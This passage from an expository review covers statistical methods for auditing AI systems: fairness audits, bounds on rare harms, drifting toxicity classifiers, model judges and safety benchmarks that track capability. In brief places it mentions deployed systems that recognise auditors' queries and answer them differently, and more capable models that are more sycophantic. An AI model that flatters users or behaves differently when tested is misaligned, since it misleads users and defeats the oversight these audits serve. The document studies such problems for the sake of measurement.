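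Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested an audit limited to 4,000 of a model's decisions. The audit tracks how much better the data fit a gap between groups above the tolerance, set at 5 percentage points, than a gap within it. It rejects the model when the evidence for a violation is strong enough, accepts it when the evidence for compliance is strong enough, and otherwise requests another decision. They ran each audit 20 times on models that predict income from two US datasets, a 2018 census survey of California and the older Adult dataset, with men and women as the groups. These are the results for the larger of the two basic models.

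| Dataset and metric | True gap (points) | Average decisions used | Audits undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 | 191 | 0% |
| California, statistical parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 25% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 80% |

Most failed audits ended undecided rather than with a wrong verdict. Pitsiorlas and colleagues conclude that equal opportunity is harder to audit, partly because the pool of relevant people is smaller. They are probably right, but the table is weak evidence for this because the equal opportunity gaps were also closer to the tolerance. The formula from Singh and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. A fixed test on all 3,362 high earners in the Adult pool always gave the right answer on equal opportunity, but this was almost guaranteed because Pitsiorlas and colleagues had calculated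 the right answer from the same people.

They also gave the auditor more than yes-or-no decisions. With the model's logits, the raw numbers it computes before turning them into probabilities, the average for statistical parity in California fell from 2,349 decisions to 708. For equal opportunity in California, probabilities reduced the average from 2,711 to 1,060, but logits usually left the audit undecided. On the Adult data, neither helped reliably with equal opportunity. A gap in average scores can also differ from a gap in decisions. If every man scores just above the cut-off and every woman just below it, their average scores are nearly equal even though all the men pass and all the women fail.

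A law that requires a verdict must therefore specify what happens when the data are inconclusive. Under the test Singh and colleagues recommend for outside auditors, the model counts as compliant until the data show otherwise, so a small sample favours the company. They suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse this and require evidence that the gap is within the tolerance. A regulator could do the same, which would give companies a reason to supply more data.

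### Rare harms

Estimating prevalence requires a different calculation because the auditor may find no cases. If a harm has prevalence p, the chance that n random conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the auditor finds none, the 95% upper bound on prevalence is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Doctors use this "rule of three" for side effects that didn't occur in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients.

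*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can't rule out a harm rate below about 0.57%, even if the model refuses every request. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful reply, a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Kaur argues against dismissing such tests altogether, and the arithmetic supports her for harms as common as 1%.

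Showing that a company has halved a low harm rate is harder. Suppose a reader thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean replies lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 6,000 clean replies, but a system with the lower rate would produce three harmful replies in 6,000 on average, so it would rarely produce 6,000 clean ones in a row. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean replies would lower the probability of the higher rate to about 7%.

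Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attack lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. An attack that works equally often on both would reveal nothing about whether the model is safe, however high its success rate. This kind of testing can show whether someone can make a model misbehave, but it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

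The rule of three also requires a true count of independent trials, n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. One developer counted challenge tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and another varied the number of attempts from 5 to 30 depending on the difficulty. Neither count can be used directly as n. A figure of "0%" with no denominator supports no bound, and rounding may have hidden a few cases. If the program that labels conversations misses half of the harmful ones, the real bound is twice as high.

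An estimate based on only a few cases is rough. The earlier estimate of 0.12%, based on 12 conversations out of 10,000, has a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.21%. Tracking changes takes even more data. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting that prevalence has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% between two months needs about 23,500 labelled conversations from each month.

### Small and overlapping groups

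A system can be fair to men and women, and to Black and white people, yet very unfair to Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier that accepts all the Black men and white women, and nobody else, accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so an audit that checks sex and race separately would find no gap.

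Checking combinations requires far more data. To estimate one group's selection rate to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs up to about 385 people from that group. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample must contain about 38,500 applicants to include that many. Sampling the group directly requires fewer people, but the auditor must know who belongs to it. In the income example from Singh and colleagues, Black people made up about 7% of the data. The figure of 855 applies if the auditor can choose a sample that is about half Black. With a plain random sample, it would rise to about 3,400.

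The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five yes-or-no attributes create 32 combinations, and ten create 1,024. If an auditor tests 32 groups separately at the 5% level, a fair system has about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Correcting for this makes each test stricter, which requires even larger samples.

Kearns and colleagues keep the data requirement manageable by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. With d yes-or-no attributes, the number of people needed for a given precision ε then grows like d/ε², even though there are 2ᵈ groups. However, this weighting makes the audit insensitive to small groups. If software selects 27% of applicants overall but rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the weighted gap is only 0.27 percentage points, so the software would pass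 the audit.

Computing time is another obstacle. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a mistreated group is about as hard as finding a rule that predicts the system's decisions from the protected attributes. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can do this for every dataset, even for fairly simple kinds of groups. Approximate methods often work, and they used one successfully on crime data with 18 protected attributes. But a mistreated group may still exist even if such a search finds nothing. An auditor also can't demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

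An auditor can concentrate on the groups that look worst instead of testing every group equally. Zhou and colleagues adapted the betting approach to this search, letting the auditor choose the next group after each result. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Finding one failing group is enough to show that the system isn't robust. If the search finds none, the auditor can certify the whole system only if the search was guaranteed to find a failing group eventually if one existed, and picking cases by intuition doesn't guarantee that.

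### When the owner changes the model

So far the auditor has measured the model in use. But an owner could replace the model after the audit, and some owners might answer the auditor differently from other users. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study an owner who may switch to any other model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the statistical parity gap is within a chosen error ε of the true gap for every such model.

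Random sampling doesn't guarantee this, even when it measures the current model accurately. In Yan and Zhang's example, a model always rejects one group, and the auditor checks a random half of the other group. The company can then change its decisions on everyone in the unchecked half, which may move the gap by up to 50 percentage points without changing any answer the auditor received.

The auditor can use fewer queries if it knows what family the model belongs to. A linear classifier, for example, computes a weighted score from a person's features and accepts everyone above a cut-off, so its answers to a few well-chosen queries reveal most of its other decisions. Yan and Zhang's method keeps track of every model in the family that fits the answers so far, and selects queries that narrow the range of possible gaps. It stops when the gaps of the remaining models differ by at most 2ε, and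 reports the midpoint. No deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer queries. However, choosing the best query takes too much computing time, so Yan and Zhang also designed a faster randomised version.

For some linear classifiers with d features, an auditor can learn the model to within an error of ε using on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, while random sampling takes about 1/ε². With 10 features and an error of 1 percentage point, that is roughly 46 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The advantage disappears for very flexible models, which can memorise the auditor's queries and behave arbitrarily on other inputs. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, cite an earlier proof that no black-box strategy beats random sampling for such models, and they calculate how much freedom this leaves the company.

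Their company wants to make the gap as large as possible, and it may change any decision except the B decisions that the auditor has checked. Let N be the number of decisions worth changing, meaning rejections in the favoured group and acceptances in the other group. If s is the size of the larger group, the company can always increase the gap by at least

(N − B)/s,

or by zero if B exceeds N. In the hiring example, the company could accept the 700 rejected men and reject the 240 selected women, so N is 940 and s is 1,000. If the auditor checks 500 of exactly those decisions, the gap can still grow by 44 points, from 6 to 50. If the auditor checks 500 applicants at random, only about 235 of them fall among the 940, and the gap can grow by about 70 points. Even the cleverest auditor would have to check 940 of the 2,000 applicants to prevent any increase.

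This is a worst case, and few employers would want to discriminate as much as possible. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, ordinary statistical models and neural networks could change less than the formula allows. But the result still limits what an auditor can promise about unchecked decisions.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, treat updates as a normal part of running a system. They object that a manipulation-proof audit, in Yan and Zhang's sense, constrains the model so tightly that the owner can hardly improve it. In their setting, the owner gives the auditor a random sample of people with the current model's decisions, and tells the auditor which family the next model will come from. The auditor doesn't need to know the current model's family. An updated model preserves the audited property if its statistical parity gap is within ε of the current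 model's gap, or of the closest value that the new family can achieve. Weak auditing requires the auditor to find one such model, and strong auditing requires finding all of them.

For a family of M possible models, a sample of the order of

(18/ε²) log(8M/δ)

is enough for weak auditing, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With a 5-point error, a 5% chance of failure and 1,000 possible models, this is about 86,000 people. A million possible models raise it only to about 136,000. These figures are guarantees for the worst case, so a smaller sample may be enough in practice.

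For the many families that contain infinitely many models, Ajarra and Basu introduce the "SP dimension", which roughly measures how many different patterns of treatment between the groups a family can produce. Weak auditing needs at least on the order of SP/ε² people, and not many more than that are enough. If a family can fit any set of decisions, however large, no finite sample is enough for either kind of auditing. Real neural networks have finitely many parameters, so this impossibility doesn't apply to them, but the sample needed may still be impractically large. With an SP dimension of a million and an error of 5 percentage points, the lower bound is on the order of 400 million people.

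In small experiments with 1,000 samples, the method's estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and by 0.8 points on data about students. An error of 2.3 points is nearly half of a 5-point tolerance.

The definition of a property-preserving update also has some strange consequences. Because statistical parity here ignores the direction of the gap, an update that turns a 6-point disadvantage for women into a 6-point disadvantage for men preserves the property. An update that removes the gap doesn't preserve the property if ε is 5 points. The employer could also reverse its decision on almost every applicant and still preserve the property, as long as the gap stayed the same. The definition suits an owner who has passed an audit and wants to keep the result, but it doesn't identify improvements.

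Most of this data is needed to guarantee something about future models in advance. The amount needed to measure a new model's gap after it goes into use doesn't depend on how flexible the model is. Detecting the 6-point gap takes about 1,700 applicants whether the software is a simple checklist or a huge neural network. If an owner can make arbitrary updates, a certificate for one version guarantees nothing about the next, but each new version can be measured with a fresh sample of the same size. This is probably the best mathematical argument for continuous auditing.

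Auditing a sample only works if the sample comes from real decisions. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, mention Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A company that recognises an auditor's queries could send them to a fairer model, and then more queries would only measure the wrong model more precisely. Auditors can guard against this by drawing cases from logs of actual decisions, as long as the company can't edit the logs.

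### Assumptions that real audits break

The calculations above assume that the auditor knows who belongs to each group. Employers often don't record this, and auditors may have to guess it from names or photographs. If they misclassify 10% of the men and 10% of the women in the hiring example, the selection rate is 29.4% for the group labelled "men" and 24.6% for the group labelled "women". The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.8 and falls within a tolerance of 5 points. A larger sample would not correct this, because the error comes from misclassification.

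True labels are often missing too. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) uses statistical parity throughout partly because it doesn't require them, and much of the theory concentrates on that metric for similar reasons. Equal opportunity does require true labels, which rarely exist for rejected applicants and may arrive late for accepted ones. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and may have replaced the model by then. Vadlamani and colleagues list delayed and missing labels, along with changing populations, among the main problems of auditing deployed systems.

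Representative samples are hard to get when people choose whether to take part. Chugg and colleagues can correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this slows the test down and requires knowing how likely members of each group were to be sampled. An auditor who relies on volunteers or complaints usually doesn't know these probabilities. Singh and colleagues advise limiting the conclusions to the population the auditor sampled, which is honest but may not satisfy a law that covers all applicants.

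Observations may also depend on one another. Suppose 1,000 users each contribute 10 chatbot conversations, and the correlation between conversations by the same user is 0.3. By the usual formula for clustered samples, those 10,000 conversations estimate prevalence only as precisely as about 2,700 independent ones. Sampling one conversation from each of 10,000 users would avoid this loss of precision, if the operator lets the auditor see which conversations belong to the same user.

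## Experiments on automatic metrics: do they measure what they claim to?

The sample-size formulas assume that an auditor can tell a favourable decision from an unfavourable one, or a harmful output from a harmless one. This is usually easy for hiring decisions, but a program often has to judge whether text is biased or toxic, and a larger sample doesn't correct the program's mistakes. Researchers have therefore tested these programs by comparing their scores with human labels, with other metrics or with how the models being scored behave in realistic use.

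### Early bias metrics

Many of the first bias metrics for language models measured associations between words instead of decisions about people. CrowS-Pairs, for instance, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences about different groups, with one sentence in each pair expressing a stereotype. The metric checks in which sentence the model assigns the shared words a higher probability. The result is informative only if no other difference between the sentences affects that probability. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Blodgett and colleagues from the same year, which found problems with the data in CrowS-Pairs, and ambiguities and unstated assumptions in the similar test StereoSet.

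Another popular metric, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), measures bias in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. For example, it checks whether male words lie closer than female words to words about careers. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in software that uses the embeddings. They made embeddings more or less biased and, after each change, measured both the WEAT score and the gap in an application's performance between groups. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". The other detected hate speech in English and Spanish.

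The two measures were positively correlated in a few set-ups, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or its sentence-level version, so this was a problem for much published work.

Later studies partly supported the metric. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the applications' own tests, so that both metrics covered the same bias. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had a noticeable performance gap on pronouns. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) had also found that the correlation depends on the data used to measure it. One metric of a model's internal bias correlated strongly with bias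 in an application, but not when the researchers measured it on a different dataset (r² = 0.025).

Delobelle and colleagues found that measured bias depended heavily on the sentence templates, word lists and method of extracting embeddings. They recommended measuring bias in applications instead. This helps only if the test closely resembles the application. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared contrived "trick tests" with realistic long-form writing tasks. The model that was least biased on the trick tests was also least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance, and bias in one realistic task was a poor predictor of bias in another.

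### Bias tests on newer models

These problems persisted when chatbots replaced embeddings. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models by three methods, using the same nationalities in each. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, but second when another language model judged its replies and third when a program compared the sentiment of replies about different nationalities.

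One BBQ question helps explain the difference. A speaker brings a British and an Iranian friend to an event and complains that the one who isn't Iranian was rude to all the guests. When asked who is a rude guest, Llama replied that the question was not answerable. BBQ counted this as an error because the expected answer is the British friend, but Berrayana and colleagues think Llama's caution was defensible, since being rude at one event doesn't make somebody a rude person.

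Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran a larger comparison with ten bias tests and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests contained 268 items on gender and occupations. Eight of the ten tests detected bias. On BBQ and one other well-known test, nearly all the models gave the neutral answer, so the scores hardly differed between models.

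The eight tests did not agree on which models were more biased. Their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), while random rankings would average 0.12. The following scores show how much the measured bias depends on the test. Positive scores indicate a lean towards men or male stereotypes, negative scores indicate a lean towards women, and zero indicates no lean.

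| Model | Describing a person | Resolving a pronoun | Choosing between equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Mistral Large had the highest scores of all ten models on the first two tests but showed no bias in hiring. An employer screening applicants and one generating stories would therefore have reason to choose different models.

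The direction of bias also varied with the format. On average, the models leaned towards male stereotypes when they wrote freely, and towards women when the test forced them to choose a candidate. In a similar test on social class, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. A developer who corrected one bias could leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

Guey and colleagues added six weaker models to check whether the original models were too similar to rank. Several tests then became more reliable, meaning that two halves of the same test gave more similar rankings. For the test that asks for descriptions of people, this reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71. Agreement between different tests remained no better than chance, even among the six weaker models alone. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things rather than measuring the same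 thing badly. They rebuilt the tests and used only 12 to 40 items in each, so they can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. They estimate that to rank models as similar as the original ones reliably, the descriptions test would need about 248 items instead of 40, and another test about 1,000 instead of 32.

Refusals are hard to score automatically. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every forced hiring choice based on names, which is arguably the right response, so the program had nothing to score. Counting refusals as zero bias would give a perfect score to a model that never answers. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting the refusal rate separately.

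*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) revisits the question of whether associations predict decisions. It tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. When asked to spread 100 probability points over possible universities and schools, the models gave high-status ones between 6 and 62 more points if the surname was elite. The models then assessed applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, using profiles that differed only in the name. The surname had a negligible effect on decisions in five models and a small or uncertain effect in the other three. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the strongest association, but the surname had almost no effect on its decisions.

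Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, indistinguishable from zero. With so few models and so little bias in the decisions, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, an audit that measured only these models' associations would have reported a large problem that hardly showed up in their decisions.

### Toxicity scores that changed without notice

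For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring toxic language was the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Researchers usually turned the score into a yes-or-no label with a cut-off such as 0.5. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day.

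Jigsaw's toxicity score depends only on the text, so a slur gets the same score whether somebody uses it as an attack or members of the targeted group use it among themselves. The service also ignored everything after the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In another test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

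Some failures came from using the service for a different purpose. One study compared its scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even with the best cut-off, the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, was only 0.33 out of 1. Toxicity and political incivility are different concepts, so a tool built to detect one could be expected to do poorly on the other. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Jigsaw published an unusual amount of information about its tool. Closed competitors may have the same flaws, but outsiders can't document them as easily.

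Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, using RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset its creators had scored with Perspective by September 2020. When the researchers rescored the same texts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, entirely because Perspective had changed.

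The researchers then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that was about six months old. Thirteen models got a different toxicity rate, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs. The least toxic models mostly kept their places. For a recent method of making models less toxic, one headline toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and the researchers found no announcement that would explain the drop.

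A company that had monitored its chatbot with Perspective over those years could have reported a large fall in toxicity without improving anything, because Perspective itself had changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the benchmark's operators should rescore everything. A continuous audit could run the same check every night. A change in the control scores means the instrument has changed, while a change only in the scores of new outputs suggests that the system or its users have changed.

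Freezing the classifier prevents this kind of drift, but people invent new slurs and coded expressions that an old classifier doesn't recognise. The control set would not reveal these failures, since its texts are equally old. An auditor who freezes a classifier therefore still needs fresh human labels from time to time.

Another weakness of Perspective as a measuring instrument was that developers also used it to build the systems it measured. Some filtered the texts it flagged out of their training data, then used it to score the finished models. If Perspective wrongly flags African-American English, as several studies found, the filter removes more of that dialect from the training data. Because the same error affects the scoring, a model that rarely produces the dialect then gets a better toxicity score.

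Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody can rescore old outputs or score new ones with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a replacement with Perspective on those texts.

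The available replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service offers a "latest" version whose underlying model may change. Guard models with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard, suit a long series of audits better because the auditor can keep the exact model and supply a written definition of harm. But changing a few words in that definition changes the instrument, so the auditor also has to keep a record of the wording.

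### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores the outputs of an AI system. An auditor gives the judge an output and a rubric that describes what to look for. The judge returns a rating, and a program combines the ratings into a metric. Measuring a new property is easier than with a fixed classifier because the auditor only has to write a new rubric.

Berrayana and colleagues used this method to measure bias. They asked each model about 350 loaded questions, such as why women tend to be too dramatic. Llama 3.1 70B then rated each reply from 0 to 10, and any reply rated below 6 counted as biased. One reply opened with the caveat that not all men are unfaithful, then listed reasons why men may be more unfaithful. It was rated 5 and so counted as biased, but it would have passed with a cut-off of 5.

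The researchers chose the share of biased replies over the average rating because an average can hide extremes. A model that gets 0 for half its replies and 10 for the other half has the same average as a model that gets 5 for every reply. But with a cut-off of 6, half of the first model's replies count as biased and all of the second's do, so the metric gives the better result to the erratic model it was meant to penalise.

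#### Agreement with people

The usual check on a judge is how often it agrees with human labels. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 99.9% of the time and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the useless judge gets 0.

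Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but this is probably only part of the explanation, because 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 when two answers are equally common. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people considered a tie. If kappa includes those pairs, difficulty with ties would lower it.

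Agreement also depended strongly on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, but 0.88 on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. These benchmarks mostly concern the general quality of answers, so they don't show how well a judge recognises demeaning text. An auditor would have to test that separately, with labels for that property.

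#### Order, length and wording

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were within one percentage point of that share, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.

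Those two judges were also among the most consistent, giving nearly the same verdicts on repeated pairs. A company that checked only for consistency of this kind would have found nothing wrong. Presenting each pair in both orders exposes the problem and is easy to automate, but doubles the number of judgments.

A preference for long answers, which earlier studies had reported as a serious problem, was negligible in all 21 judges. This result comes from one rubric for comparing pairs, so it may not apply to others. Judges can also vary from run to run. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time with output randomness set to zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a higher setting.

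*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that rubrics and reference answers made judges more accurate on ordinary examples, but less accurate on examples that the researchers had altered to exploit gaps or misleading details in that material. Judges also tended to give similar scores on separate criteria, even when an answer was clearly weaker on one of them. A rubric with separate scores for accuracy and respect might therefore measure the same overall impression twice. Judging each criterion on its own reduces this effect but takes more work.

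#### Judging one's own outputs

A judge model may be biased towards its own outputs or similar ones. This matters when a developer uses one of its models to audit another. In the experiment by Berrayana and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B was both the judge and one of the five models under test, so its own score is hard to interpret.

A judge may give its own outputs high marks because it is biased or because those outputs are better. An auditor needs human labels to tell whether the judge is more lenient with its own outputs than with equally good ones from elsewhere. A statistical correction can also help. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) jointly estimated the effects of individual judges and the quality of the models from MT-Bench comparisons. The correction changed the order of about one pair of models in ten.

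The largest upward corrections went to models affiliated with a provider. If judges had simply favoured their own providers' models, the correction should have lowered those models' scores. The paper attributes the shifts to the tournament's design, which suggests that favouritism isn't the only judge effect worth checking. Collecting more judgments under the same design would not have removed the distortion.

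### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate classifier or judge gives misleading results when the harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a month, and 0.1% of them encourage self-harm. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
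| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, or about 8%, are harmful. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Perspective's scores had a similar problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them on an evenly split dataset, although toxic comments are much rarer than that in most places.

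The share of flagged conversations, 1.09%, is about 11 times the true prevalence. It is also a poor guide to changes, because a nightly chart could hardly distinguish a doubling of harmful conversations from a small rise in the false positive rate. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, the flagged share would rise only to 1.18%. If that number stayed the same and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the flagged share would rise to 1.19%.

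#### Correcting the estimate with human labels

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can calculate the true prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which gives the correct 0.1%. But the auditor would have to know the false positive rate very precisely. With an estimate of 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.21%, and with 1.1% it gives a negative number. Checking 1,000 harmless conversations would determine the false positive rate only to within about 0.6 percentage points.

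It is usually better to have people label a random sample of this month's flagged conversations and another of the unflagged ones. If they label 500 flagged conversations and find 41 harmful ones, the auditor can estimate that about 890 of the month's flagged conversations are harmful, with a 95% interval from roughly 630 to 1,150. A random sample of 500 from all conversations would probably have contained no harmful ones. The classifier is therefore useful for finding harmful conversations even though most of its flags are wrong.

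The number of harmful conversations is harder to estimate among those the classifier didn't flag. The classifier missed 100 harmful conversations among 989,110, so a sample of 2,000 would most likely contain none. By the rule of three, the auditor could then conclude only that the classifier had missed at most about 1,500. Adding the estimate for the flagged conversations gives a total prevalence between about 0.09% and 0.24%, before allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate. Narrowing this range takes many more human labels.

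Comparing groups requires a separate sample from each. Suppose 0.1% of conversations in each of two dialects are harmful, but the classifier's false positive rate is 1% for one dialect and 2% for the other. The classifier flags 1.1% of conversations in the first and 2.1% in the second, which looks like a large difference in behaviour. Correcting both figures with the average error rate would leave most of this false difference in place.

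#### Errors that the correction leaves in

This correction treats the human labels as the truth. If the people labelling the conversations don't recognise a coded threat, the corrected estimate leaves it out too. Wallach and colleagues warn that even widely used labels may never have been properly validated. The Perspective API's public definition of toxicity, for example, required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason alone. More such labels would bring an estimate closer to the annotators' rule, not to the published definition.

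The correction also applies only to the conversations the auditor sampled. Last year's error rates may be wrong after an update to the chatbot or the judge, or when users bring up new topics. If the log contains only single messages, annotators can't identify harm that depends on the rest of the conversation.

### Safety scores and general capability

A benchmark can have correct labels and reliable scoring and still measure mainly how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on a few dozen models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and the score on each safety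 benchmark, where higher safety scores mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

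For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore probably raise its ETHICS score just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on sycophancy, however, and were more likely to repeat what the user wanted to hear. The researchers suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behavior may not, but they advise measuring the correlation each time instead of guessing.

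A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates strongly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whether because of safety training or because it knows more. The cause may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know how the system behaves, but it matters when a company claims that a particular safety measure worked. A low correlation isn't evidence that a score is good, since a random number would have one too.

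The correlation between a test's scores and capability can depend heavily on the version used. BBQ also has questions that supply enough information to answer them, and scores on those had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. BBQ includes these questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but some developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported scores on them as a safety result.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended this work to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each is safe. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on which score is used. The correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16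 for the share of safe records that the model recognised as safe.

R-Judge's official metric is the F1 score, which depends partly on the share of records that are unsafe. That share is about 53%, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, even though they distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

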